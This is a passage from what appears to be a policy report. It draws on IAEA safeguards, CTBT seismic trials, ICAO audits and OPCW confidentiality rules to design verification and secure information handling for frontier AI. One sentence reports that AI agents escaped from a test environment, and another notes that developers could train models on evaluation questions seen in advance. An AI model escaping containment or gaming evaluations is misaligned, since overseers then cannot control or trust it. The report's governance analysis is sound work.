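Measurement errors stop a plant's material accounts from balancing exactly. Ramisch put the uncertainty at 1 to 2%. In a plant that separated 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1% would be 10 kilograms, and the IAEA assumed that a country needed 8 kilograms for its first bomb. Experts therefore spent much of the 1970s and 1980s arguing over whether anyone could safeguard a large German or Japanese plant properly. Fischer called this "mufomania", from "material unaccounted for". He thought that a government wanting a bomb would build a secret plant instead of taking small amounts of plutonium from an inspected one.

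India's first nuclear test, in 1974, had been a warning. *IAEA and International Safeguards* points out that India made the plutonium in plants outside safeguards while the IAEA inspected others. India had not joined the NPT, so it had no duty to declare those plants. In 1990, a year before the Iraqi discoveries, Mullen wrote that the agency had succeeded partly because its technical job was limited, and he listed searching for secret facilities among the things it could not do.

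The decision to begin with small reactors does not fully explain why the IAEA kept to declared sites, though. The negotiators of 1971 knew that a state might build a secret plant, but they saw no chance that governments would let inspectors roam a country looking for one. They expected intelligence services to find the plant and the IAEA to follow with a special inspection. The IAEA therefore had the right to inspect undeclared places, but it had never used that right before the Gulf War. Fischer adds that South Africa's large stock of highly enriched uranium caused some surprise inside the agency but led to no action. After twenty years of checking declared stocks, the staff had apparently come to see that as their whole job.

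Even a bolder inspector at Tuwaitha might not have found much, because a high earth bank hid the important buildings. Fischer thinks that only a low flight over the site would have revealed what was there. In July 1991 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, told the board that the agency could find secret programmes if it had information about where to look, a right to go there at short notice, and the backing of the UN Security Council.

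In 1992 IAEA laboratories found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite images showed two camouflaged sites that probably held waste from that work. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, demanded a special inspection, and the agency's board supported him. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium programme but put off inspection of the two sites for at least five years.

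The Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, was partly a response to that confrontation. It gives inspectors access to any building on a nuclear site and to factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if the factories hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask for such visits without accusing anyone. European governments objected that the visits would endanger commercial secrets, so the protocol allows managed access like that used by the chemical inspectors. The agency hoped to save money by spending less time at ordinary power reactors. The board approved the text in May 1997, after 55 committee meetings.

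Each state still had to accept the protocol separately. More than 130 have, but several with nuclear programmes, including Argentina and Brazil, held out for decades.

### Seismic trials before a test ban

The seismologists began their work when a treaty was even further off. After the partial test ban of 1963, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of on-site inspections and argued that each country's own seismographs were enough to police a full ban. Seismology was therefore the only part of verification that both sides could work on. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data.

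One station can record a tremor but usually can't locate it well. Several stations can, by comparing the times at which the waves reached them. The group tested the exchange in three trials, known by the initials GSETT:

| Trial | What countries sent | How they shared it |
|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1, 1984 | Short lists of measurements, such as arrival times and wave heights | Through the weather services' telecommunications network |
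| GSETT-2, 1991 | Recordings of the ground motion itself | Through four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| GSETT-3, from 1995 | Continuous recordings from a core group of stations | Through one centre near Washington |

The early steps required little of governments. Seismologists already exchanged earthquake readings, each country ran its own stations, and taking part did not commit governments to a ban. Full recordings were more sensitive, because other countries could use them to judge for themselves whether a tremor was an explosion, and to learn how good the station was. The Soviet Union agreed to exchange them in 1986, after a successful trial, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power since 1984, so the trial alone may not explain the decision.

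Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had stopped testing. The experts had already tried out a network design that they could give the negotiators. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was ready for signature in September 1996, which would have been difficult if the technical work had started only when the negotiations did.

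The treaty has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, partly because opponents still doubted, fifteen years after the trials began, that anyone could detect very small or well-hidden tests.

The monitoring network operates anyway, under a preparatory commission in Vienna. It is designed to have 321 stations, which record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. It detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when many of the stations were still unfinished. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, member states let the commission send data directly to tsunami warning centres, first as a trial and from 2006 as a permanent service. Civil uses like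 this give a government reasons to keep its stations running even if it has lost interest in the ban. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would continue to operate its stations.

But the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty enters into force. It has only rehearsed such inspections, including in a large exercise in Jordan in 2014. The gradual work has therefore succeeded up to the point where foreigners would have to enter a state's territory to investigate, which is about where the negotiators stopped in 1963.

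### From private to public aviation audits

ICAO, a UN agency, sets safety standards for international flights. Its auditors check how well governments supervise their airlines, pilots and aircraft, mainly by examining laws, records and licences and interviewing officials. They see few secrets comparable to those in a nuclear plant. But if a state does badly in an audit, other countries may restrict its airlines.

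The audits became more demanding and more public in stages. From 1996 a government could ask for an assessment, and ICAO kept the results confidential. From 1999 every member had to accept regular audits, and the other members received a summary. ICAO widened the audits in 2005 to cover nearly all its safety standards and gave members the full reports. The public began to see results soon afterwards. Governments agreed in 2006 that by March 2008 ICAO would publish the names of states that refused to release their results. Since 2014 it has also told the public about serious safety problems that a state has not fixed.

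The United States strongly influenced the first two steps. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the US aviation authority began assessing foreign governments whose airlines flew to America. In 1994 it began publishing the results. If a government failed, the US could bar its airlines from adding American routes. An international audit by ICAO was easier to accept than a US verdict, and it might prevent each country with a large market from running its own inspections.

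The voluntary assessments also helped, because they found enough weak national authorities to convince the heads of civil aviation, at a meeting in 1997, that waiting for invitations would not work. ICAO moved to publishing its audit results after another run of fatal crashes in 2005. By then it had been auditing its members for years, so it had results to publish and governments knew what an auditor's visit involved.

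ICAO's example may apply best to the standards body that Trager proposes for AI, which would check governments rather than companies. It is weaker evidence about access to company secrets, because the audience for ICAO's audit reports grew much more than the auditors' access did. A government may let ICAO publish a report on its licensing office and still refuse to let a foreigner examine model weights.

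### Did the small tasks earn the larger ones?

The timing suggests that crises and great-power pressure did more than trust to help inspectors gain access. The IAEA's rules widened after the Soviet reversal of 1963, the NPT and the discoveries in Iraq. Fischer, writing from inside the agency, noticed that governments with advanced industries kept the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was going well, but were ready to give it more to do when something went wrong. Even admitting failure could help. In 1981 the IAEA told its board that it could no longer verify the fuel at one power reactor in India and another in Pakistan. Both governments then came under pressure and accepted extra measures.

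Earlier work also appears to have mattered. In 1958 Japan asked for IAEA inspectors to replace American ones, and the United States agreed, but only once the agency was "prepared to undertake this service". The transfer took place in 1963, after the IAEA had written rules and carried out its first inspection. Fischer says that experience with individual plants in the 1960s did much to equip the agency for the NPT. The seismologists' work helped the treaty negotiators in the same way. This doesn't show that governments granted access as a reward for good work, but an agency with no inspection experience would have been much less able to take advantage of a crisis.

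Preparation can also go unused. In the mid-1970s the IAEA studied whether groups of countries could jointly own the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so that each country would watch the others. It published a comprehensive plan, but no government adopted it. These three agencies are also a biased sample, because they survived long enough to be studied, and bodies that never moved beyond easy tasks are easier to forget.

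Shocks do not always lead to more access. The North Korean crisis strengthened the case for the Additional Protocol, but inspectors in North Korea itself had to wait. American officials cared more about stopping further plutonium production, which they could achieve by negotiation, than about learning how much plutonium the country already had, so they accepted a delay in finding out. The IAEA's unusually wide powers in Iraq also tell us little about what states would ordinarily consent to, since Iraq accepted them under a Security Council resolution after losing a war.

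The evidence best fits a combined explanation, in which small tasks gave each agency methods and trained staff, and outside events determined when it could use them for more sensitive work. We can't measure how much each factor contributed, because we can't observe what would have happened without the Gulf War. But the IAEA checked declared material for twenty years under INFCIRC/153 without gaining routine access to undeclared buildings, then obtained it within six years of the discoveries in Iraq. Through good conduct alone, it would probably have gained this access much later, if at all.

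Shared alarm may be less likely with AI. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the atomic bombs of 1945 had made the danger plain before governments created the IAEA, while experts still disagreed about whether, when and how advanced AI would threaten global security. But a country that controls advanced chips could require buyers to accept inspectors, just as countries that wanted American reactors had to.

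An AI body that begins with simple checks could at least avoid one of the IAEA's mistakes by also visiting a few undeclared sites every year, some chosen at random. The IAEA had a right to look beyond declared sites from the start of full-scope safeguards, but left it unused for so long that invoking it amounted to an accusation. Regular visits would give inspectors practice and make the next request less alarming.

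## Protecting what inspectors learn

More visits would give an AI verification body more practice, but also more confidential information to protect. The OPCW has published detailed rules for handling such information. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the principles, and the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) turns them into office procedures, including who must approve a photocopy.

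### The path of one document

Suppose inspectors visit a plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical and need the plant's process flow diagram, which shows how the tanks, reactors and pipes connect. Competitors would also like to see this diagram. Under the annex, inspectors can ask only for what their task requires, and the plant can keep sensitive drawings locked up on its own premises. Under the policy, this is expected to happen in most inspections. The inspectors would read the diagram on site, and their report would contain only facts relevant to compliance.

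Information can also leave by accident. Dust or residue on inspectors' clothes and instruments can show what a plant makes, so under OPCW rules inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their equipment or leave a detachable part of it behind. The host gets a copy of what they take away. If it regards something as confidential and has no copy, that material can't leave without its consent. An AI body could adopt this rule on copies and consent almost unchanged, and a company would then know exactly which of its secrets were outside the building.

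The host cannot use secrecy to hide a violation, though. If the inspectors still consider a fact relevant after consulting the host, they include it in their preliminary findings.

If the diagram does travel to The Hague, it needs one of three classifications:

| Classification | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
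| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection plans, facility agreements |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Process diagrams, site photographs, samples, customer lists |

The government that supplies a document chooses its confidentiality level. If it hasn't chosen one, inspectors must treat sensitive material as Highly Protected. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, the OPCW's deputy head, Melono (2024), described a new "OPCW OFFICIAL" label for all unclassified papers. When every paper has a label, people can see that a page without one is a mistake.

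Staff at headquarters, however senior, need a work-related reason to see the diagram. For Highly Protected material, they also need written authorisation in each case. The plant's government receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance for information about its territory, but the annex gives it no veto. Where practical, files carry a code instead of the plant's name. The OPCW records who has had access to the diagram and when. Copying it normally requires a senior colleague's consent, and staff number each copy.

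The policy also requires a classified computer network with guarded hardware, supervised repairs and regular checks of the access records. It does not require the network to be isolated, or physically disconnected from the internet. To steal data from an isolated computer, a thief has to reach it in person or through someone who uses it. But staff still have to move files onto it, often with a portable drive, which can carry malware. Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010, probably arrived that way.

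Analysis can make information more sensitive. A table of every plant in a country could serve as a list of targets, even though the output of one plant may interest nobody. A new document therefore takes at least the classification of its most sensitive source, and a higher one if the combination reveals more. A register of data centres and their chips would clearly reveal more than its separate entries. Samples can also reveal details of a process that have nothing to do with weapons, so laboratories sign secrecy agreements and destroy or return the samples afterwards.

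The policy calls for a record of each document's destruction and for rules on witnesses, but it sets no general deadline. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the supplying government says otherwise. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, while the annex's own ban on disclosure has no end date. Five years might be long enough to protect many AI training methods, which go out of date quickly, but it would be too short to protect the location of a military data centre.

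### How many governments see it

Some confidential information goes to every member of the OPCW. Each government is entitled to the others' initial and annual declarations, so that it can judge for itself whether those governments are complying. It must protect the declarations at least as well as comparable secrets of its own. If the OPCW asks, the government must explain how it handles them and name the people who have received them.

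OPCW members traditionally sent classified papers by diplomatic bag, which could delay declarations and the planning of inspections. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) describes an electronic alternative that began in 2014. By April 2026, 69 of the 193 members had registered for it, and members had used it to send 42 of the 72 annual declarations received that year. Since its launch, it had carried 2,588 documents from members, about 86% of them classified. The OPCW also used it in 2025 to send redacted declarations to 35 governments. An electronic system makes deliveries easier to track, but it also exposes them to remote attacks.

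The IAEA shares much less with its members. Under INFCIRC/153, the model agreement of 1971, it may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The main exceptions are staff who need the information and the agency's 35-member board, which can receive specific details it needs to supervise safeguards. The agency can publish summary information about nuclear material if the board and the states concerned agree. Inspectors can also examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises without sending it to Vienna. The Additional Protocol of 1997 also requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting secrets, which the board approves and reviews.

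The drawback of confidentiality is that most IAEA members see the agency's conclusions but little of the evidence. Mullen noted that the agency has had to balance openness about its results against the possible misuse of sensitive information.

A simple calculation shows why the number of recipients matters. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each government has a 1% chance of losing a document to a spy or a leaker in a given year, and that these chances are independent:

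chance of at least one loss with 35 recipients = 1 − 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.30

chance of at least one loss with 193 recipients = 1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.86

An AI body could use both models. It could send every member simple totals, such as each country's declared number of chips, which governments could compare with their own intelligence. Training logs and evaluation details would be safer under the IAEA's rule.

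### What an injured company can do

The OPCW treats any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, even if it was accidental and harmless. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure also breaks the rules. When a member alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate, and must normally issue a progress report if the work takes more than three months. Those involved receive the full final report, and any other member can ask for a version with the secrets removed. Employees who leak face disciplinary action, and former employees who do so can lose financial entitlements and any chance of working for the OPCW again.

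Prosecution is harder because the staff have legal immunity for their official work. The Director-General can waive it, but only when an individual is responsible for a serious breach that has caused damage. Governments then have to work out, case by case, whose courts have jurisdiction.

Suppose an inspector sells the process diagram to the plant's main competitor. The company has to persuade its own government to complain, because the procedures give companies no right to start a case. It can't claim compensation from the OPCW, because the annex excludes liability for breaches by staff. The head of the OPCW decides whether to waive the inspector's immunity, even though the scandal would embarrass the organisation. If a court does convict the inspector, he or she probably couldn't afford to compensate the company for losing its market.

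The policy leaves compensation by governments to their own laws and agreements. The 1998 US law that implements the convention fills much of this gap by letting companies sue the US government over harm caused by inspectors. An AI agreement could require every member to pass a similar law. This would expose governments to large claims, because the loss from one stolen frontier model could be many times the body's annual budget.

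The IAEA's model agreement has more favourable terms. It provides for claims over damage from safeguards to be settled under international law and allows binding arbitration of many disputes. But these rights also belong to the state, so the company still depends on its government to exercise them.

The OPCW has a separate Confidentiality Commission for disputes between a member and the organisation, or between two members who choose to use it. Its 20 part-time members, four from each of five world regions, begin with mediation. If that fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations. Two member governments in dispute can agree to accept a binding decision, but the policy has no such provision for disputes between a government and the OPCW. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate institution in The Hague, keeps the commission's registry because, according to a 1997 OPCW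 document, using the organisation's own legal office could look like a conflict of interest.

The OPCW considers its confidentiality commission essential to trust in its rules. Yet by May 2016, 19 years after the commission was created, nobody had asked it to settle a dispute, according to the OPCW (2016). Its members practise on invented cases at their annual meetings. The lack of real disputes may mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, that governments prefer to complain in private, or that any leaks went unnoticed.

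### Spies and thieves

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, outside a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. Their hire car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's wifi network. The OPCW was then examining samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England. The Netherlands expelled the four men the same day and made the case public in October, when US prosecutors charged them and three other GRU officers.

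The laboratories that worked for the OPCW were targets too. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* says that Russian agents had been spying on the Swiss laboratory at Spiez, which was analysing the Salisbury samples. Russia also secretly obtained the laboratory's confidential report. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted from it at a news conference and suggested that the poison might have been BZ, an incapacitating agent. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had come from a control sample, which its laboratory had prepared to check the analysts' work.

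The OPCW had to explain part of its testing method in public because someone else had chosen a misleading extract. Leaked internal papers later contributed to a longer dispute about its investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An AI body would face the same difficulty if a state published half of an evaluation and the rules barred the body from publishing the rest.

The IAEA's best-known data theft was less serious. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency, and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA said the data came from an old server it had already shut down. Its head, Yukiya Amano, did not believe the thieves had taken sensitive safeguards information. But a list of experts' addresses helps an attacker write convincing fake emails, and the agency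 could have avoided the loss by deleting the list once it no longer needed it.

A more damaging case took much longer to emerge. In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare for inspectors' questions. The IAEA wrote in a May 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents.

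None of these incidents is known to have exposed a company's trade secrets, which fits Mullen's finding that the commercial risk from inspections had been small. States apparently cared more about what the inspectors knew and what they would do next. The OPCW's policy classifies inspection plans as Protected, one level below a factory's process diagram. For an AI body, forthcoming test questions or a list of suspected sites might deserve the highest classification.

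### An AI evaluator's precautions

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, published an account of its precautions in February 2026. METR has six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small group within the organisation can see. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is.

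At METR, only researchers working on an evaluation can question the model and read its answers. They also use a separate, private copy of the testing code, because the usual code is open to the wider team or the public, and changes made for one model could reveal something about that model.

Many of the rules concern careless talk. New employees practice answering questions designed to draw out secrets. The guidance warns them about meeting titles, which appear on screens outside the rooms, and about betting on subjects where they may have inside knowledge. Staff also avoid confirming that METR has no access to a particular model, because if they always said so when it was true, refusing to answer would imply that METR had access. They keep a log of slips and near-misses and discuss what went wrong.

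METR requires strong login methods and approved devices, restricts which programs can run on its computers, and carries out security tests and audits at least once a year. It has also obtained SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed at a particular date. The more demanding Type II covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

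These precautions are sensible against criminals, gossip and a dishonest employee with limited access, but they provide little evidence that METR could resist a state. METR reports no test against an attacker with the resources of an intelligence service, which could bribe staff, bug an office or break into a software supplier. Its account also covers only access to models and information about them, not storage of a developer's weights.

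METR's incentives also differ from those of a treaty body. A developer can stop inviting METR after a leak, which gives METR a strong reason to be careful. If an international body had a legal right of entry, companies could not shut it out after a leak, so they could reasonably ask for stricter rules and better proof.

### The security that weights would need

A stolen process diagram still leaves the thief with a factory to build, while stolen weights need only suitable chips and software. They are also easy to move. The 500-billion-weight model in the earlier training-log example would take up about one terabyte if each weight occupied two bytes, and a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second, the transfer would take:

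8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the building's outgoing connection were limited to one megabit a second, the same theft would take about 93 days, and the security staff would have a much better chance of noticing. This limit would not protect training methods, though.

Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research institute RAND, provide a useful yardstick. They define five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

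| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking units on standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations |

A body that stored frontier weights would need SL5. It might hold models from several rival companies and countries, so a single break-in could yield more than an attack on any one developer. For chip registers, unpublished evaluations and inspection plans, SL4 seems a reasonable minimum, because states already spy on inspection agencies for that kind of information. SL2 might be enough for a body that worked only with published material.

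In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. That help creates a political problem for an international body, because China would suspect a backdoor if American specialists secured the body's servers, and the United States would suspect one if Chinese specialists did.

AI has also made software harder to defend, because models now find flaws much faster than people did. Defenders can use the same models, but a small international body would depend on its suppliers to repair most of the products it used, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. A clean security test from a year ago is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. The body's own work adds another risk, because its evaluators may have to run models that are skilled at hacking, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped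 from one test environment.

These problems are a reason to leave the weights with the developer and send inspectors there, as the IAEA does with sensitive reactor designs. The developer would need SL5 security, but it needs that anyway. Inspectors would then depend on a computer that the developer controls, so they would need some way to check its results.

### Proof of good security

The OPCW's assurances that it protects secrets come largely from inside the organization. Its Office of Internal Oversight is separate from the units that handle secrets and audits how they do so, but the Director-General supervises both. The annual report to members must cover breaches, alleged breaches and lost documents, which is useful. The 2026 update on the electronic system mentions regular security audits but not their results. Governments that have worked with the OPCW for decades may accept this,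 but a new AI body would have to give outsiders more assurance.

The body could start by admitting outside auditors, including some from rival states, to examine its security systems together and report to all members. If American and Chinese specialists signed the same findings, neither government could easily dismiss them. But the auditors would learn how the defences worked, so the body might let each of them see only part of the system.

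Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, produce more direct evidence. The body could publish a summary listing the systems tested, the number and seriousness of the flaws, and how long repairs took, while withholding the details of any flaw not yet fixed. The summary should also state how much effort the testers made, because five people failing to get in after a month is weak evidence that a hundred would fail in a year.

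The body could also practise on dummy data before it held anything valuable. Companies would supply invented training logs and worthless weights, with small differences between copies so that a leaked one could be traced to its source. Suppose the body handled 60 such files and none leaked. If each file had the same independent chance p of leaking, the highest value of p reasonably consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, would satisfy:

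(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

So after sixty trials without a leak, the true leak rate could still be almost 5% per file. The calculation also assumes that leaks are detected and that thieves can't tell a dummy from a real file. A patient spy might take nothing until the real secrets arrived, so the body should keep adding marked dummies after it starts real work.

Prompt disclosure of incidents would help outsiders interpret a clean record. The agreement could require the body to report each incident to the affected company immediately and to all members within a fixed number of days. Minor mistakes would have to carry light penalties, or staff would be tempted to hide them. A body that reported and corrected several minor mistakes would probably be more believable than one that claimed to have made none.

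Holding less information is the most dependable protection, because it limits the damage even if every other measure fails. After checking a training log, the body might need to keep only its conclusion, the date and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which is a short number computed from it. Nobody could feasibly reconstruct a large log from its fingerprint, but even a tiny change to the log would almost certainly produce a different number. If a dispute arose, the company would produce the log again and the body would check that the fingerprints matched. The company could refuse or claim to have lost the file, so the agreement would have to require the company to keep it and treat its loss as a violation.

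## Checking a claim without seeing the secret behind it

Inspectors would have less to protect if they never received the secret. Since the 1990s, nuclear scientists have worked on information barriers, which are devices or procedures that measure something secret and show inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Engineers are now designing equivalents for AI. Under a rival proposal, governments would let each other's inspectors see nearly everything instead of waiting for this equipment.

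### A sealed box for plutonium

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium than their weapons programmes needed. In 1996 Russia proposed that the IAEA monitor the surplus so that neither country could put it back into weapons, and the three began the Trilateral Initiative. Some of the plutonium was still in classified forms, such as weapon parts. The IAEA's usual instruments would have shown inspectors what these parts contained, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

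The team first looked for an instrument that was incapable of picking up anything classified. It found none, according to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who ran the IAEA's office for the project. It decided instead to put ordinary instruments behind a barrier that would answer three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
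- Does its mass exceed a minimum agreed for that site?

If the minimum were 500 grams, a part with 600 grams and a part with 4 kilograms would produce the same green light.

Langner, Hsue and colleagues describe the design in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (2001). An operator places the closed container in a shielded chamber and presses a switch. Detectors measure gamma rays and neutrons and send the readings through shielded cables to simple computers, which have no hard drives and run programs that nobody can rewrite. The computers compare the readings with the agreed limits and send the answers through a one-way link to a display. The readings stay in memory that goes blank without power, and a separate security circuit cuts the power if anyone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement.

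The machine also has an open mode for unclassified samples, in which inspectors can see the raw readings and check that the lights match them. The security circuit has no data connection to the measuring computers, so their software can't detect which mode is on. This makes it harder to write a program that works properly in tests but gives false results on real weapon parts.

### Why both sides have to trust the same machine

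The host needs to be sure that the box leaks nothing, so it might look for a hidden transmitter. The inspector needs to be sure that the box isn't rigged, for example with a secret switch that turns every light green. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) calls the host's examination "certification" and the inspector's "authentication".

One side's examination can undermine the other's. If the IAEA supplied the machine, American and Russian security officers would examine it by methods they wouldn't disclose. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that they might then reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If they returned it, the IAEA would have to make sure they hadn't altered it. A machine supplied by the host would raise the same suspicion from the start.

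The three parties therefore agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. Joint design lets each side learn why every part is there, so an unexplained component stands out. It also encourages them to keep the equipment simple, because each extra function has to be examined. The parties could also build several identical machines and let the inspector choose one at random to take apart and another to use.

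A jointly designed machine is still difficult to test. Inspectors normally check an instrument with a sample whose contents they know, but the most realistic samples would be weapon parts, which they may not examine. Two American prototypes also developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. Langner and colleagues report that engineers lost much time looking for the causes because the barrier also hid diagnostic information. An inspector in the field would have had trouble telling such a fault from fraud.

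The first prototype, shown at Los Alamos in June 1999, ran partly on a Windows desktop computer. The United States had not certified it for secret items, and nobody had authenticated it. In August 2000, a second American machine measured a real US weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. The Americans had certified it for that site, and it checked six properties in about an hour. Russia built a third machine from a joint design and demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009. Russian officials had certified it for use there, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

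By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. Its final report, in 2002, found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. Shea says the initiative ended because the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it. Mayhew agrees that political support ran out, but adds that the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay, or when material could leave monitoring. The experts therefore seem to have meant that they saw no insurmountable obstacle, even though they did not have a machine that all three parties accepted.

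The parties had also chosen the relatively easy task of showing that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, whether or not it had come from a warhead. They had considered checking that each object was a real warhead, but that would have exposed much more.

### Britain and Norway try it together

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first project of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain could not share weapon secrets with Norway, so the team started with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that both could discuss freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. Hoibraten (2011) reports that each country built a prototype from the same agreed design.

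The later version checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a limit. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes 2012 tests at Dounreay, Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams. The team improved the instrument's accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples.

It also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read, but another program has to translate it into instructions for the chip, and that program could add something. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to the chip's own instructions.

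The two governments describe the result as a research tool and say that using it in real inspections would be challenging. An exercise at a British nuclear weapons site in 2010 showed one reason. Norwegians played the inspectors and British staff played the hosts, who withheld the building's plans and details of how the weapon container was built. The inspectors could not tell whether their seals would hold or whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector, and they left without a workable plan for using the detector. They knew too little about its surroundings for even a perfect instrument to help much.

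*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted system. The prototype it describes uses the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections, because nobody was planning such inspections at the time. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Helguero and Hammon) proposes supplying the hardware separately from its built-in software. An American project from 2005 to 2008 instead tried ordinary commercial products, on the theory that either side was less likely to have tampered with them. These products made the machine easier to build but harder to authenticate, because they contained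 so many functions it didn't need.

Another approach is never to record the secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) builds on a proposal by Glaser, Barak and Goldston for comparing a warhead with one already known to be genuine. Inspectors fire neutrons through both objects and count how many get through at each spot. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the count needed to bring a genuine warhead's total to the same number at every spot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one spot and 450 at another. The host loads 700 and 550, and both totals come to 1,000. A genuine warhead gives 1,000 everywhere, apart from random variation, so the totals reveal nothing about its design.

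The host might load false counts to match a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. A cheating host then has at most an even chance of escaping each round:

chance of escaping ten rounds = (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a related way to keep secrets out of the record, which is to count neutrons at chosen energies without recording a full spectrum. This removes the need to authenticate digital hardware. But inspectors still need one warhead they know is genuine, which they could, for example, take from a deployed weapon chosen at random.

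### The same check in a data centre

AI inspectors face a similar problem, because they have to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses. Chinese and Western researchers surveyed the options in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November through the Safe AI Forum. They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, oversight relies on people who inspect sites and records, proof on mathematical evidence that an outsider can check, and infrastructure on equipment that both sides trust. The researchers regard the three as complementary and say that the methods vary in maturity.

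Three designs combine proof and infrastructure in different ways:

| Design | Inputs | Output | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually verified data centre | A model, secret test questions and test code that both sides have approved | A score, or pass or fail | Proposed | Both sides must trust the building and everything in it |
| Confidential computing | An encrypted model, encrypted tests and approved code | The result and a record, signed by the chip, of which code ran | Available on recent chips | The chip's owner or maker may be able to cheat |
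| Narrow-purpose verification hardware | Traffic between chips or power readings, and a list of declared jobs | Match or mismatch | Mostly research | Methods of analysis are unfinished |

In a mutually verified data centre, specialists from both sides would examine and seal the building and the computers. Both sides would read the test code and confirm that the installed copy had the same cryptographic fingerprint as the one they approved. The developer would deliver its model encrypted, and inspectors would compare its fingerprint with that of the model in public use. The examiners would add their questions, also encrypted, because a developer who saw them beforehand could train the model to answer them. The computers would run the test, release the score and erase everything else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists proof of secure erasure as one of the supporting technologies.

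Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral site for such a centre. The centre could also re-run samples of declared training to check a company's account of what its chips did. If 1% of the declared work were false, inspectors who re-ran 300 randomly chosen pieces would find a false one about 95% of the time. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors must allow a margin of error, and a company could try to hide cheating within that margin. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

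### Who checks the checking code?

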